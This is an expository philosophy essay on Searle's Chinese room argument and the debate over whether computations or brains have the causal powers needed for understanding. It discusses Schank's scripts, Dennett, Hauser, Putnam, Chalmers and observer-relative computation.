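# Causal Powers of Computations and of Neurons, and Integration into a Larger System as a Condition for Understanding

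## The Chinese room and the question of causal powers

The Chinese room is a thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules. The American philosopher John Searle (1980) used it in *Minds, brains, and programs* to argue that running a computer program cannot by itself give a machine understanding. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with 27 comments from researchers in cognitive science and Searle's replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's argument has probably been discussed more than any other philosophical argument in cognitive science since Alan Turing proposed his test for machine intelligence in 1950.

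Most of that discussion concerns whether the man, the room, or something else in the story understands Chinese. Searle also claimed that people understand things because their brains have certain causal powers, and that a program does not guarantee those powers. In one of the 27 comments, Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher of the University of Sussex agreed that causal powers matter but thought Searle had looked for them in the wrong place.

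### Schank's story program

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that took in short stories and answered questions about them. This is difficult because stories leave most things out. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In another, the man is very pleased with his hamburger, gives the waitress a large tip and pays his bill. Although neither story mentions eating, readers say that he ate the hamburger only in the second.

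Readers get the answer from what they know about restaurants, and Schank proposed writing that knowledge down in a form a machine could use, in units he called scripts. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, he defines a script as a fixed causal chain of events that make up the normal course of a familiar situation. His restaurant script has four roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier) and four scenes. The customer comes in, finds a table and sits down; gets a menu, decides and tells the waitress; receives the food and eats it; and asks for the check, tips, pays the cashier and leaves. Each action creates the conditions for the next and carries a code for its type: PTRANS for a person moving somewhere, ATRANS for a thing changing hands, MTRANS for passing on information, and INGEST for eating.

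The chain can branch, since customers in a cafeteria pick up their own food, but the branches meet at eating and paying, which define the script. Words such as "restaurant" and "diner" activate the script. Schank saw that he would have to restrict this, or a sentence about delivering fuel oil to a restaurant would activate it too.

A program of this type matches the sentences of a story to steps in the script and fills in the steps between them. If John goes into a restaurant and orders a hamburger, the finished representation also includes John sitting down, which is not in the story. The method would handle Searle's two stories roughly as follows. In the script, the tip and the bill come after the eating, so a story that reaches them would normally include the eating, whereas the man who storms out leaves the normal sequence early. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*,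 described their program SAM as "capable of using scripts to understand", and Searle's argument is about the word "understand".

Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the thesis that the right program is enough to give a computer a mind. Applied to Schank's program, strong AI amounts to two claims: that the machine literally understands the story, and that what the machine and its program do explains how human beings understand it. Searle added in a note that he was not attributing these claims to Schank. He did not object to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for stating and testing hypotheses about the mind. He also thought the details of scripts didn't matter, and wrote that the same argument would apply to Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program ELIZA, to Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, and to any simulation of human mental life on a Turing machine, the standard abstract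 model of a computer.

### Inside the room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He reads English but knows no Chinese, and he isn't even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating it with the first. The rules identify the Chinese symbols entirely by their shapes, which is all he means by "formal". The people then give him a third batch, with more rules in English for handing back certain Chinese shapes in response to certain shapes in that batch.

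Unknown to Searle, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call what he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. The room is Schank's set-up with Searle in place of the computer.

He then adds a comparison that gives the example much of its force. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those questions in the ordinary way. Suppose the programmers become so good at writing rules, and he so good at following them, that his Chinese answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Anyone reading the slips of paper would then find his answers equally good in both languages. But he knows that the English story is about a man and a hamburger, whereas with the Chinese story he knows only which symbols to write after which others.

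The Chinese room had a precedent in the "paper machine" that Turing described in 1948, a chess program written in plain English for a person to carry out by hand. The person did not need to know how to play, or even that the game was chess. Turing was still optimistic about intelligent computers.

Searle concludes from the room that the first claim of strong AI is false. He has the right input and output and can be given any program, yet he understands nothing of the Chinese stories. He argues that a computer running the program has nothing he lacks, so it understands nothing either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the reasoning in two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run a program for Chinese without coming to understand Chinese.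 It follows that strong AI is false. The argument is valid, and one exception is enough because the first premise covers any system that runs the program. The thought experiment therefore has to establish the second premise.

Searle is more guarded about the second claim. If the program can run where there is no understanding, it is not sufficient for understanding, but it might still be part of what goes on when a person understands a story. Searle calls this "an empirical possibility" and says he has not shown it to be false, only that nobody has given a reason to believe it.

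Some of Searle's early critics objected that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agreed. He understood stories in English, less well in French, and less still in German. But he did not understand Chinese at all, and his argument needed only clear cases of understanding and of its absence. He held that the computer, like his car and his adding machine, understands nothing. He thought people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools extend human purposes, and that this way of speaking does not show that the door knows anything.

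### Program, process and machine

A program is a set of rules for changing symbols based only on their form. In the Chinese room, the program is the English rule book, which does nothing until someone follows it. When the man follows it, he finds a shape on a page, compares it with another, and copies out a third. These physical events are the running process. The machine is the physical system in which they happen, here the man together with his paper and pencil. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation that it really carries out.

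The same program can run on very different machines. Searle cites Weizenbaum, who showed how to build a computer out of a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. A programmer can therefore specify a program completely without mentioning what the machine is made of. Many people in AI found this attractive because it would let them study the mind without studying the brain, but Searle thought it was a fatal flaw. This also explains why he accepted that machines can think, since brains are machines that think, but denied that anything could think solely because it runs the right program.

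Searle's critics made use of the difference between the process and the machine. In one version of his story, the man memorises all the rules and does the work in his head, so nothing is left outside him. McCarthy (1980), one of the founders of AI, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, called this man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll. He wrote that everyone will agree that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but contended that Jekyll does if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

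### Meaning, roles and experience

Searle says the man knows what the English words mean but not what the Chinese ones mean. Philosophers call the general feature intentionality, the property of being about something, which covers much more than intending to do things. A belief is about its subject, a desire is about what would satisfy it, and a fear of dogs is about dogs. Some mental states, such as a vague anxiety with no object, lack intentionality. A belief that it is raining is right or wrong depending on the weather, and it remains the same belief whether it is put into English or Chinese, even though the symbols have quite different shapes. On Searle's account, the symbols in a computer have shapes and rules for combining them (a syntax) but no meaning (a semantics) beyond what programmers and users read into them.

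His wider target was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material plays that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to door stops, since anything that does the job is a door stop, whatever it is made of. Functionalism allows that a creature without human nerves could be in pain, which functionalists counted in its favour. The Chinese room bears most directly on one branch of functionalism, the computational theory of mind, which treats minds as information-processing systems.

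Doubts about functionalism predate the Chinese room argument. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the whole population of China telephoning one another, following lists, so that their calls matched the pattern of neurons firing in someone in pain. He wondered whether the nation as a whole could plausibly be in pain while no citizen felt any.

Block's example is mainly about feeling, while Searle's 1980 paper is about understanding, which is a separate question. Understanding a sentence means grasping what it means, whereas being conscious means having any experiences at all. A newborn baby is presumably conscious but understands no sentences. Whether understanding is possible without consciousness is more contested, and people who think it is can hold that a program might produce understanding without producing consciousness.

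Searle links understanding to consciousness. In 2010, he restated his result by saying that implementing a program is not sufficient "for consciousness or intentionality". According to the encyclopedia, the 1980 argument does not directly support the claim about consciousness, although the restatement fits Searle's account of meaning, which closely connects understanding and consciousness. This link affects how persuasive the Chinese room is. Most readers accept that the man does not understand Chinese, since he would surely notice if he did. If understanding could occur in him without his awareness, his own report would be weaker evidence than it seems.

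### Causal powers

A causal power is what a thing can bring about in given conditions. For example, a brass key can open a front door partly because of its shape and the hardness of its metal. A wax copy of the same shape would bend in the lock, but a steel copy would work as well as the brass one, so the key does not have to be brass. If a locksmith changes the lock while the key lies in a drawer, the key can no longer open the door, even though the key itself has not changed. Its power to open the door therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its shape and material.

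Searle's argument is about the power to produce understanding or other mental states, which we can call productive power. It differs from control power, which is the power to guide behaviour in the world fast enough to succeed. A system might conceivably have control power without productive power, as Searle would say of a robot that moved around a kitchen without having any thoughts.

Sloman and Croucher agreed with Searle that the processes he describes in the room do not amount to understanding. They disagreed about the reason.

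Searle answers that brains produce understanding through the causal powers of their biology, and that running a program does not by itself supply those powers. An artefact could understand only if it had causal powers equal to the brain's, though it might have them with a different chemistry.

Sloman and Croucher answer that the relevant causal powers belong to computational processes rather than brain cells. On their view, a process amounts to understanding only if it can interact with beliefs, motives, perceptions, inferences and decisions in a suitable larger system. This requirement is the integration condition.

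## What Searle means by the causal powers of the brain

In the abstract of *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle set out his argument as five propositions and noted what kind of support each has.

| | Proposition | Its support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality in human beings and animals. | Searle assumes this as an empirical fact. |
| 2 | Running a computer program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality. | Searle argues for this with the Chinese room. |
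| 3 | The brain cannot produce intentionality by running a program. | He calls this a strict logical consequence of 1 and 2. |
| 4 | Any mechanism that can produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. | He means this as a trivial consequence of 1. |
| 5 | Nobody could create intentionality artificially just by designing programs. They would have to duplicate the causal powers of the human brain. | He derives this from 2 and 4. |

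Both sides accept the first proposition, that the brain is the source of intentional states, as Whitmer points out in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, a paper that defends Searle. They disagree about which feature of the brain is responsible. Supporters of strong AI think it is the program the brain runs.

The third proposition holds if it means that a brain can't produce intentionality by running a program alone. If a brain could, running that program would be sufficient for intentionality, which contradicts the second proposition. Searle made this restriction explicit in a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, where he wrote that brains cannot produce mental contents "solely in virtue of" implementing a program.

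Searle's case against strong AI would be just as strong without the fourth proposition, which we can call the equal-powers claim. The second proposition alone is enough to show that nobody could create intentionality just by designing programs. Only the part of the fifth proposition about duplicating the powers of the brain depends on the equal-powers claim.

Searle more or less said so in his replies to the 1980 commentaries. Some commentators had treated the brain's causal powers as in themselves an argument against strong AI, and he called this a misunderstanding. He wrote that whether a given machine has powers equivalent to the brain's is an empirical question. He argued only that running a program does not guarantee those powers.

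### What a program can cause

This depends on Searle's view that a formal program has no causal powers of its own except the power to produce its next stage when a machine runs it.

Once a story program like Schank's has matched "ordered a hamburger" to a step in the restaurant script, its rules lead to the next step. A laptop that runs the program also gets warm and drains its battery, while a man who follows the same rules with a pencil may get a cramp in his hand. Since the program is the same in both cases, these effects must come from the laptop and the man. Searle thinks this holds for everything a machine does while it runs a program, apart from moving to the next step. If the program supplied any further power, every machine that ran it would have that power, but someone could always run the same program on a different machine that lacks it.

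We can check this for warmth with a thermometer. For understanding, the argument depends heavily on examples of a machine that runs the right program but clearly does not understand. One example is the man in the room. Searle devised another to answer what he called the brain simulator reply, which he had heard at Berkeley and MIT.

The reply proposes a program that simulates a brain instead of using a body of knowledge about restaurants. The program reproduces the firing of neurons at the synapses (the junctions between them) in a native Chinese speaker who is understanding a story and answering questions about it. Many parts of the program can run in parallel, as processes in a brain presumably do. If we deny that this machine understands the story, wouldn't we also have to deny that the Chinese speaker does?

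Searle found this an odd proposal from supporters of strong AI, who had hoped to learn how the mind works without learning how the brain works. He still answered it, by imagining a man who operates an elaborate set of water pipes. The man receives Chinese symbols and looks up in an English rule book which valves to turn on and off. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. After the man has turned the right valves, the Chinese answers come out at the far end.

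Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He also denied that they understand it together, arguing that the man could in principle memorise the layout and do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He concluded that the simulation copies the wrong thing about the brain, because it reproduces the formal structure of the firings but not their power to produce intentional states.

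The pipes show that the pattern of firing can exist without the chemistry of neurons, but the dispute is about whether understanding disappears along with the chemistry. Here Searle relies on his readers to find it absurd that plumbing could understand Chinese. Having the man imagine the pipes doesn't help Searle much. Nobody could keep track of a brain's worth of synapses, so we have little idea what doing it would be like. And anyone who thinks the pipes understand can say the same of the process in the man's head, as McCarthy did about Dr. Jekyll.

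In his 1990 letter, Searle gave a less demanding version. He wrote that cocaine interferes with the reabsorption of the chemical messenger norepinephrine at certain synapses. He then imagined arranging beer cans to match the pattern of the synapses and bombarding them with ping-pong balls to match the activity of the norepinephrine. He thought no neurobiologist would believe that the cans must therefore be feeling a cocaine high. He was objecting to the claim that the cans must be conscious because having a certain pattern is all there is to consciousness, not to the idea that they might be conscious for all we know.

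### Martians and photosynthesis

Searle wrote that letter in reply to the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who had attributed to him the view that computers cannot be conscious because they are made of transistors instead of neurons. Searle said he did not hold this view.

In 1980 Searle had allowed that Martians might have intentionality even though their brains were made of different stuff. He compared this to asking whether something chemically different from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis, the process by which plants use light to make sugar. A chemist would have to find or build such a thing and see whether it makes sugar, because thinking about the word "photosynthesis" can't answer the question. In the letter he used flight as the comparison instead, saying that aeroplanes do not need feathers but do need the same capacity to overcome gravity that birds have.

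Photosynthesis also illustrates Searle's distinction between simulating a process and duplicating it. A computer simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar, and a simulation of lactation makes no milk. He suggested that people expect the mind to be different because they are still dualists without realising it. They treat the mind as having no essential connection with the physical properties of the brain, even though they don't believe in an immaterial soul.

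Two of his other remarks are harder to reconcile with what he says about Martians. He wrote that intentionality is as likely as lactation or photosynthesis to depend on "the specific biochemistry of its origins". He also said that nothing built from water pipes, stones or toilet paper could have intentionality, because these are "the wrong kind of stuff". If which materials can produce understanding is an empirical question, we should investigate water pipes before ruling them out. His argument that programs are insufficient for understanding doesn't rule them out either, because pipes have physical properties in addition to any program they run.

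In his published reply, Maynard Smith raised the related question of what consciousness depends on. Searle had said that it does not depend on whether the units are neurons or transistors, and had also rejected the idea that it depends on how the units are arranged and behave. Maynard Smith argued that something must have happened between the time when no organisms were conscious and now, when some are. Searle's answer has to be that consciousness depends on physical powers that neurons have and that other materials may or may not share. In 1980 he admitted that he did not know how the brain produces mental phenomena, so he could not say what those powers are.

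### Three readings of "equal causal powers"

The equal-powers claim means something different depending on whether it is about a machine matching the brain's productive power, its control power or its biochemistry.

Searle used "causal powers" to mean the power to produce effects, so his claim is that anything that produces understanding must have the power to produce it. He wrote in the letter, "I hope that sounds tautological, because it is."

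The title of MacQueen's (1990) commentary, *Not a trivial consequence*, contradicts Searle's description of the claim. Searle (1990) replied in *The causal powers of the brain*, under the subtitle "The necessity of sufficiency", which fits the reasoning in the letter of the same year. Brains have some power that is sufficient for causing consciousness. Any other system that causes consciousness must also have a power sufficient for causing it, but it can have that power through a different chemistry, so it does not need neurons.

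The letter is also worded more carefully. In 1980 Searle wrote that a mechanism needed "causal powers equal to those of the brain", but in the 1990 letter it needs the "relevant" powers, "at least equivalent" to the brain's. The new wording excludes powers of the brain that have no bearing on consciousness, and it allows for a machine whose powers exceed the brain's.

But a tautology cannot exclude any machine, because we would already have to know that a computer doesn't understand before we could say that it lacks productive power.

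On the second reading, anything that understands must be able to control behaviour as well as a brain does. This is false, since a paralysed woman may understand everything people say to her while being unable to control her body at all. Searle didn't mean this either. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987), a philosopher who defended strong AI, quotes a letter in which Searle wrote that control powers "by themselves are irrelevant". Dennett also reports that Searle often conceded that silicon chips might perfectly reproduce a brain's input and output in real time. Requiring equal control power would therefore give Searle no reason to exclude computers.

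On the third reading, a machine must have the brain's biochemistry, which would exclude every electronic computer. This requirement does not follow from the fact that brains produce intentionality, and the Martian example contradicts it. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, illustrates the mistake with explosives. Atomic bombs cause death, and dynamite does not have the causal powers of an atomic bomb, but it would be silly to conclude that dynamite can't kill anyone.

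Even a careful defender can confuse the brain's power to produce intentional states with the physical mechanism that produces them. Whitmer proposed that a machine has the same causal powers as a brain if its parts work in the same way as the brain's, or in an analogous way. Because the parts of a brain interact through biochemical electrical currents, he concluded that a machine will have the same intentional states only if its parts interact electrically in an analogous way.

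Whitmer assumes that such parts would be enough for intentional states, but concludes that nothing else would be. This step requires the equal-powers claim, which is trivial only if "powers" means the power to produce those states, whereas he has defined the word by how the parts work. He himself suspected that his conclusion was too strict, since magnetic or optical parts might also be enough.

Searle's comparison with engines suggests a more useful kind of equality. If his petrol engine drives his car at seventy-five miles an hour, a diesel engine that does the same must have at least the same power output. Engineers can measure power output, and engines of different designs can have the same amount. Perhaps brains have some comparable quantity that computers lack.

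Hauser replied that Searle had said little about what the quantity might be, beyond suggesting that it was chemical and not computational. He added that finding it in brains would not show that computers lack minds. A petrol engine's horsepower depends on its displacement (the volume its pistons sweep) and its compression ratio. An electric motor has neither, but it produces horsepower through electromagnetic properties that contribute nothing to a petrol engine's output. Similarly, brains might produce minds through chemistry and computers through electrical switching. The analogy doesn't show that electrical switching can produce a mind.

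### Hauser's charge of equivocation

Hauser accused Searle of equivocating, or using one phrase in two senses, in the following argument. Any system that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. No existing computer has causal powers equal to a brain's. Therefore no existing computer causes a mind.

If "causal powers" means productive power, the first premise is trivially true, but the second assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. If it means all the physical powers of a brain, the second premise is plainly true, but nothing supports the first. The argument looks sound only if the reader switches between these two meanings.

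Searle never set the argument out like this, and Hauser didn't claim that he had. Hauser surmised that many readers supply it themselves, encouraged by the way Searle writes. Searle's stated aim was narrower. In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, Searle (1990) asked whether a machine could think just by implementing a program, and treated this as a question about the abstract properties of programs, not the causal properties of physical systems. He answered in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that a program's syntax does not by itself guarantee mental contents.

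Hauser's charge doesn't refute that answer, because the answer doesn't use the equal-powers claim. But the charge counts against stronger conclusions about computers. Hauser quotes Searle as saying that he had not tried to prove that "a computer cannot think", but also that the idea was scientifically "out of the question". The absence of a guarantee doesn't support the second statement. Having four legs doesn't guarantee that an animal is a dog, but many four-legged animals are dogs.

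### Dennett's objection that the power leaves no trace

Dennett did not object to the idea that brains have special causal powers. He thought it might well be impossible to program an electronic digital computer to control the swift, intelligent behaviour of a normal human being, because no such computer would be fast enough. He was prepared to bet that anything as clever in real time as C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, would have an organic brain controlling it from somewhere.

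That is a claim about control power, and someone could refute it by building the robot. Dennett objected that no such test is possible for Searle's productive power, because it has "no telltale effect on behavior (internal or external)". He counted everything observers can detect inside the body as behaviour, down to the activity of RNA.

Searle says it is an obvious empirical fact that brains produce intentionality. Dennett illustrated the problem by supposing that only some brains do, and that left-handers' brains merely imitate the control powers of the others. Asking left-handers wouldn't settle the question, because they would give the same answers either way. Dennett thought it strange to call a question empirical if no more than one person could have evidence about it. He compared the power Searle ascribes to brains with the one Descartes ascribed to immaterial souls.

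In a paper that Dennett quotes, Searle distinguished the brain's power to produce mental states from its power to produce relations between input and output, and held that having the second implies nothing about having the first. He accepted that a robot that functioned successfully in the world "might be a total zombie", meaning that it would behave as if it had a mind without having one.

Searle had met a similar challenge in 1980, when critics at Yale asked how he knew that other people understood Chinese, if not from their behaviour. He replied that the problem was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. But elsewhere in the same paper he did explain how we know in the case of dogs and apes. He wrote that we can't make sense of their behaviour without supposing that they have mental states, and we can see that they are made of similar stuff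 to us, so we assume that similar causes are at work in them.

This covers left-handers, whose brains are made of the same stuff as everyone else's, but not Martians or silicon chips, which might behave as we do despite being made of something different. Searle called these cases empirical, but Dennett complained that he never explained how anyone could investigate them, even in principle. Searle asks each of us to imagine that our own head is opened and turns out to contain silicon chips. Each of us would then know that chips can produce intentionality, but, as Dennett pointed out, the discovery wouldn't settle the question for anyone else.

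Searle can reply that productive power does have effects. His view, which he calls biological naturalism, is that brain processes cause mental states and that these states are features of the brain. He compares consciousness to the solidity of a table, which is a real feature of the table and not something added to its parts. If consciousness is a physical feature of this kind, it can have physical effects, so a woman's pain may help cause her to pull her hand out of a flame.

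But a zombie would pull its hand out too. Productive power may have observable effects in people, but Searle allows that some other mechanism could produce the same effects, so an observer cannot use them to tell whether the power is present. Dennett has shown that the comparison with photosynthesis fails at an important point, since a chemist who finds a strange plant on Mars can test it for sugar. He has not shown that productive power does not exist.

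### The connection principle

Dennett concluded that Searle's real subject was consciousness. He thought Searle had shown at most that syntax does not make a system consciously experience meaning, and had mistaken this for a proof that syntax does not give the system meaning. Searle had not considered that a system might grasp meanings unconsciously.

Searle already thought that intentionality was connected to consciousness. In 1979 he wrote that he believed only beings capable of conscious states could have intentional states, but that he did not know how to demonstrate it. In 1990 he offered an argument for what he called the connection principle, which says that an unconscious state can be intentional only if it could in principle become conscious. For example, a woman who is fast asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, because the belief can come to mind when she wakes.

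The principle rules out much of what cognitive scientists describe as unconscious thought. Most English speakers pronounce a hard *g* in "finger" but not in "singer". A linguist might explain this by saying that they unconsciously follow a rule. If no speaker could become conscious of following it, Searle would say that there is no such mental state, only brain processes that lead people to pronounce the words as they do.

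Searle's argument starts from the fact that people always think about a thing in some particular way. A man who has never heard of H₂O can want water without wanting it as H₂O, although they are the same substance. Searle held that no outside description of the man's neurons could settle whether he wants it as water or as H₂O, whereas a conscious thought does settle it. On his view, an unconscious desire counts as a desire for water because of the conscious thought it could cause.

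A functionalist would dispute the step about neurons. The man goes to the tap when he is thirsty and ignores a bottle labelled "H₂O". Such differences in what he does and infers might determine what he wants, without any appeal to what he could consciously think.

If the connection principle is right, productive power is the power to cause consciousness, or at least states that could become conscious. A machine with no capacity for consciousness would then understand nothing, however well it controlled its behaviour. The man in the Chinese room would also be in a good position to say whether he understands Chinese, although the principle allows that he might understand it without yet being aware that he does.

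Without the principle, we can conclude much less from the absence of consciousness. Searle denied that understanding is a feeling or an experience. But Hauser quoted him as writing in 1992 that "the mind consists of qualia, so to speak, right down to the ground", where qualia are the felt qualities of experience. Hauser pointed out that if Searle is right that a pocket calculator has no experiences, we could conclude either that calculators don't really calculate or that calculating doesn't require consciousness.

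## Whether a running computation has causal powers of its own

Sloman and Croucher ascribe causal powers to computational processes. This makes sense only if a machine carries out one computation and not another, whatever anyone thinks about it. In 1980 Searle assumed this when he allowed that computers follow formal rules. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he withdrew the concession and wrote that he should have seen the problem earlier. He argued that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, so something computes only in relation to someone who treats it as computing.

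### The wall that runs Wordstar

Searle started from Turing's definition of a computing machine as one that writes and erases 0s and 1s on a tape. A home computer contains voltages that engineers have agreed to treat as 0s and 1s, not the symbols themselves. A computer could also be made of other things. Searle mentions Ned Block's logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn's flock of pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine.

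Supporters of the computational theory of mind compared computers with carburettors, which can be made of brass or steel. Searle thought the comparison failed, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect and so can't be made out of pigeons. A computer only needs states that we can assign 0s and 1s to, and we can assign those to anything. He concluded that, on the textbook definition, the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, since some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

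Searle didn't explain how to find the pattern, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already done something close to that in his book *Representation and Reality*. As Schweizer (2012) recounts in *Physical Instantiation and the Propositional Attitudes*, Putnam offered a proof that we can interpret every open physical system as realising every finite automaton. An open system is one that outside influences can reach, which includes any ordinary object. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them.

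### Putnam's mapping for a two-state machine

A machine could have two states, A and B, and no input, with the rule that A leads to B and B leads to A. To find this machine in a stone, we watch the stone for four minutes. Its atoms jostle, the sun warms it and passing lorries shake it, so it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. We call its conditions in the four minutes s1, s2, s3 and s4.

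We define A as "the stone is in s1 or s3" and B as "the stone is in s2 or s4". These definitions are odd, but whether the stone satisfies them is a physical fact. Over the four minutes, the stone goes through A, B, A and B, as the rule requires.

If we change only the definitions, the same four minutes also count as a run of a different machine, in which A leads to B and B leads back to itself.

| Minute | Condition of the stone | Machine that alternates | Machine that stays in B |
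|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | A | A |
| 2 | s2 | B | B |
| 3 | s3 | A | B |
| 4 | s4 | B | B |

With more minutes and more letters, the method works for an automaton of any size. If going through the states of the right automaton were enough to have a mind, the stone would have every possible mind. Putnam took this to refute the idea that computation is what makes something a mind.

### Chalmers's conditions

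The philosopher David Chalmers replied that Putnam's standard for implementation was far too low. The stone matches the machine on a single run, but a system implements the machine only if it would also have matched it given different inputs or a different starting state.

The difference shows when the two-state machine has an input. A lamp with a push-button is either on or off. Pressing the button changes its state, and otherwise it stays as it is. Suppose someone presses the button at the end of every minute, so that the lamp is off, on, off and on, and someone taps the stone at the same moments. If we label s1 and s3 "off" and s2 and s4 "on", the stone matches the lamp so far.

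If nobody had pressed or tapped at the end of the second minute, the lamp would have stayed on. The stone would have been in a condition slightly different from s3, and our mapping has no label for that condition because we built the mapping from the conditions that actually occurred. We could label it "on" afterwards, but then we would be working out what the lamp does and assigning the result to the stone. Chalmers's first requirement is therefore that the transitions hold for every state and every input, including inputs the system never receives.

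He saw that this wasn't enough. Suppose we attach a paper strip to the stone that records, minute by minute, whether anyone tapped it. Each possible history of taps produces a different strip, so we can label all the strips in advance. We label a strip "on" if it shows an odd number of taps and "off" if it shows an even number, and the labels will be right whatever people do. But we could label the same strips to match any other automaton that takes taps as its input, because the strip only stores past taps and the automaton's states come from our labels.

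Chalmers's second requirement rules out the paper strip by considering machines whose states have parts. For example, a two-digit counter might go through 00, 01, 10 and 11 as someone presses a button. The right digit changes at every press, and the left digit changes only if the right digit is 1 at the time. A device that implements this counter must have a separate part for each digit, and the left part must depend on the right part as the rule says. If someone forces the right part from 1 to 0, the next press must leave the left part unchanged. The paper strip fails because each digit depends on the whole record, so changing a piece of the paper can't alter just one digit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) summarizes the requirement as an isomorphism, or exact match of structure, between the causal relations among a system's parts and the transitions of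 the automaton.

Schweizer thinks both of Chalmers's restrictions are too strong. When a person works through a Turing machine with pencil and paper, no sketch of the tape causes the next, yet this is the standard example of carrying out a computation. We can answer that the person is part of the machine, and his reading of one sketch causes him to draw the next. Schweizer then supposes that the man in the Chinese room tosses a coin at every step and follows the rule only if it lands heads. The coin lands heads every time, so he hands out the right answer. Schweizer counts this as an implementation because the right states occurred in the right order.

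In one sense the man has certainly completed the computation. But a lucky run is poor evidence of causal powers, because on the next story the coin will probably land tails and the answers will stop.

Schweizer also objects that no physical device gets every possible input right. A pocket calculator that takes numbers of up to six digits can't add a million to a million, and he thinks it depends on our purposes how many sums a device must be able to do before it really adds. This is a fair point about the infinite machines of mathematics, which no physical object fully realises. It has less force against Chalmers, who can say that the calculator meets every condition for implementing a finite adder with a six-digit limit.

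### Whether causal structure needs an observer

Searle expected replies like Chalmers's. He agreed that a stricter definition, one requiring causal relations among the program's states, could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs Wordstar. He thought this would not solve the deeper problem, because a physical state counts as a computational state only when someone gives it that role. He wrote that we might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but they would not function as chairs until somebody used them that way. Similarly, scientists might find a pattern in his brain that matched the text editor on his computer, but his brain would still not be editing text.

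He made the same point about explanations of vision, which often describe the brain as computing an object's shape from its shading. We could equally ask how a nail uses the force of the hammer and the density of the wood to compute how far it has to go into the board. The nail computes nothing, although someone might find it useful to describe it as if it did.

In *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, Preston defends a version of Searle's point. He thinks that what a laptop computes depends on a past decision by its designers, who must have assigned 0 to one range of voltages and 1 to another, and could have done it the other way round. He compares this with money. Whether a piece of paper is a banknote has an objective answer, but the answer depends on what a central bank once did. Preston drops some of Searle's wording. He says observation has little to do with the matter,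 since nobody changes what a laptop is computing by looking at it. He also denies that a property must depend on people if it is absent from physics, since hearts pumped blood before there was anyone to call them pumps.

The function a logic gate computes depends on which voltage stands for 1 and which for 0. Suppose a circuit has two inputs, and its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high voltage stands for 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit is an AND gate. If high voltage stands for 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same circuit is an OR gate. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, makes the general point that even on strict definitions, very simple devices implement several quite different automata at once.

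But swapping the labels doesn't change what the circuit does. It still gives a high output for exactly one of the four combinations of inputs, and if it controls a valve, the valve still opens on the same occasions. The output therefore depends on the inputs in the same way whatever convention is used to name the gate. Sloman and Croucher need only this dependence, because they require processes that interact in certain ways, and the interactions occur whether or not anyone has labelled the voltages.

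Searle could answer that these are just electrical facts, and that calling them computation adds nothing. This is partly a dispute about the word "computation". If we use it to mean the causal structure that a program specifies, then computations exist without observers, and strong AI becomes the thesis that the right causal structure is enough for a mind. Nothing about AND and OR gates refutes that thesis, so Searle would need the Chinese room or some other argument about understanding to refute it.

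Other philosophers accept that computation is relative to a point of view but deny that this has major consequences. *Computation in Context* (2024) defends the view that once we have settled on a way of regarding a system, it is a substantial question whether the system implements a given computation. Shagrir agrees with Searle that we decide to describe the brain as a computer rather than discover that it is one. He adds that even if the content of some computers' states depends on us, the content of the brain's representations need not depend on anyone.

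### Lerchner's mapmaker

The most discussed recent version of Searle's argument comes from Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. He says that his conclusions are not his employer's (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026). *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) argues that computation cannot produce experience because computation depends on a being that already has experience.

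Lerchner calls someone who treats physical states as symbols a mapmaker, since he thinks "observer" suggests someone who just looks on. A transistor may settle at a steady five volts without anyone's help, which he calls discretization. But only a mapmaker can treat that voltage as a symbol from a fixed set, such as 0 and 1, a further step he calls alphabetization. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, yet the mapmaker treats both voltages as the same symbol. Lerchner concludes that the computation follows the mapmaker's rules and not the physics of the chip.

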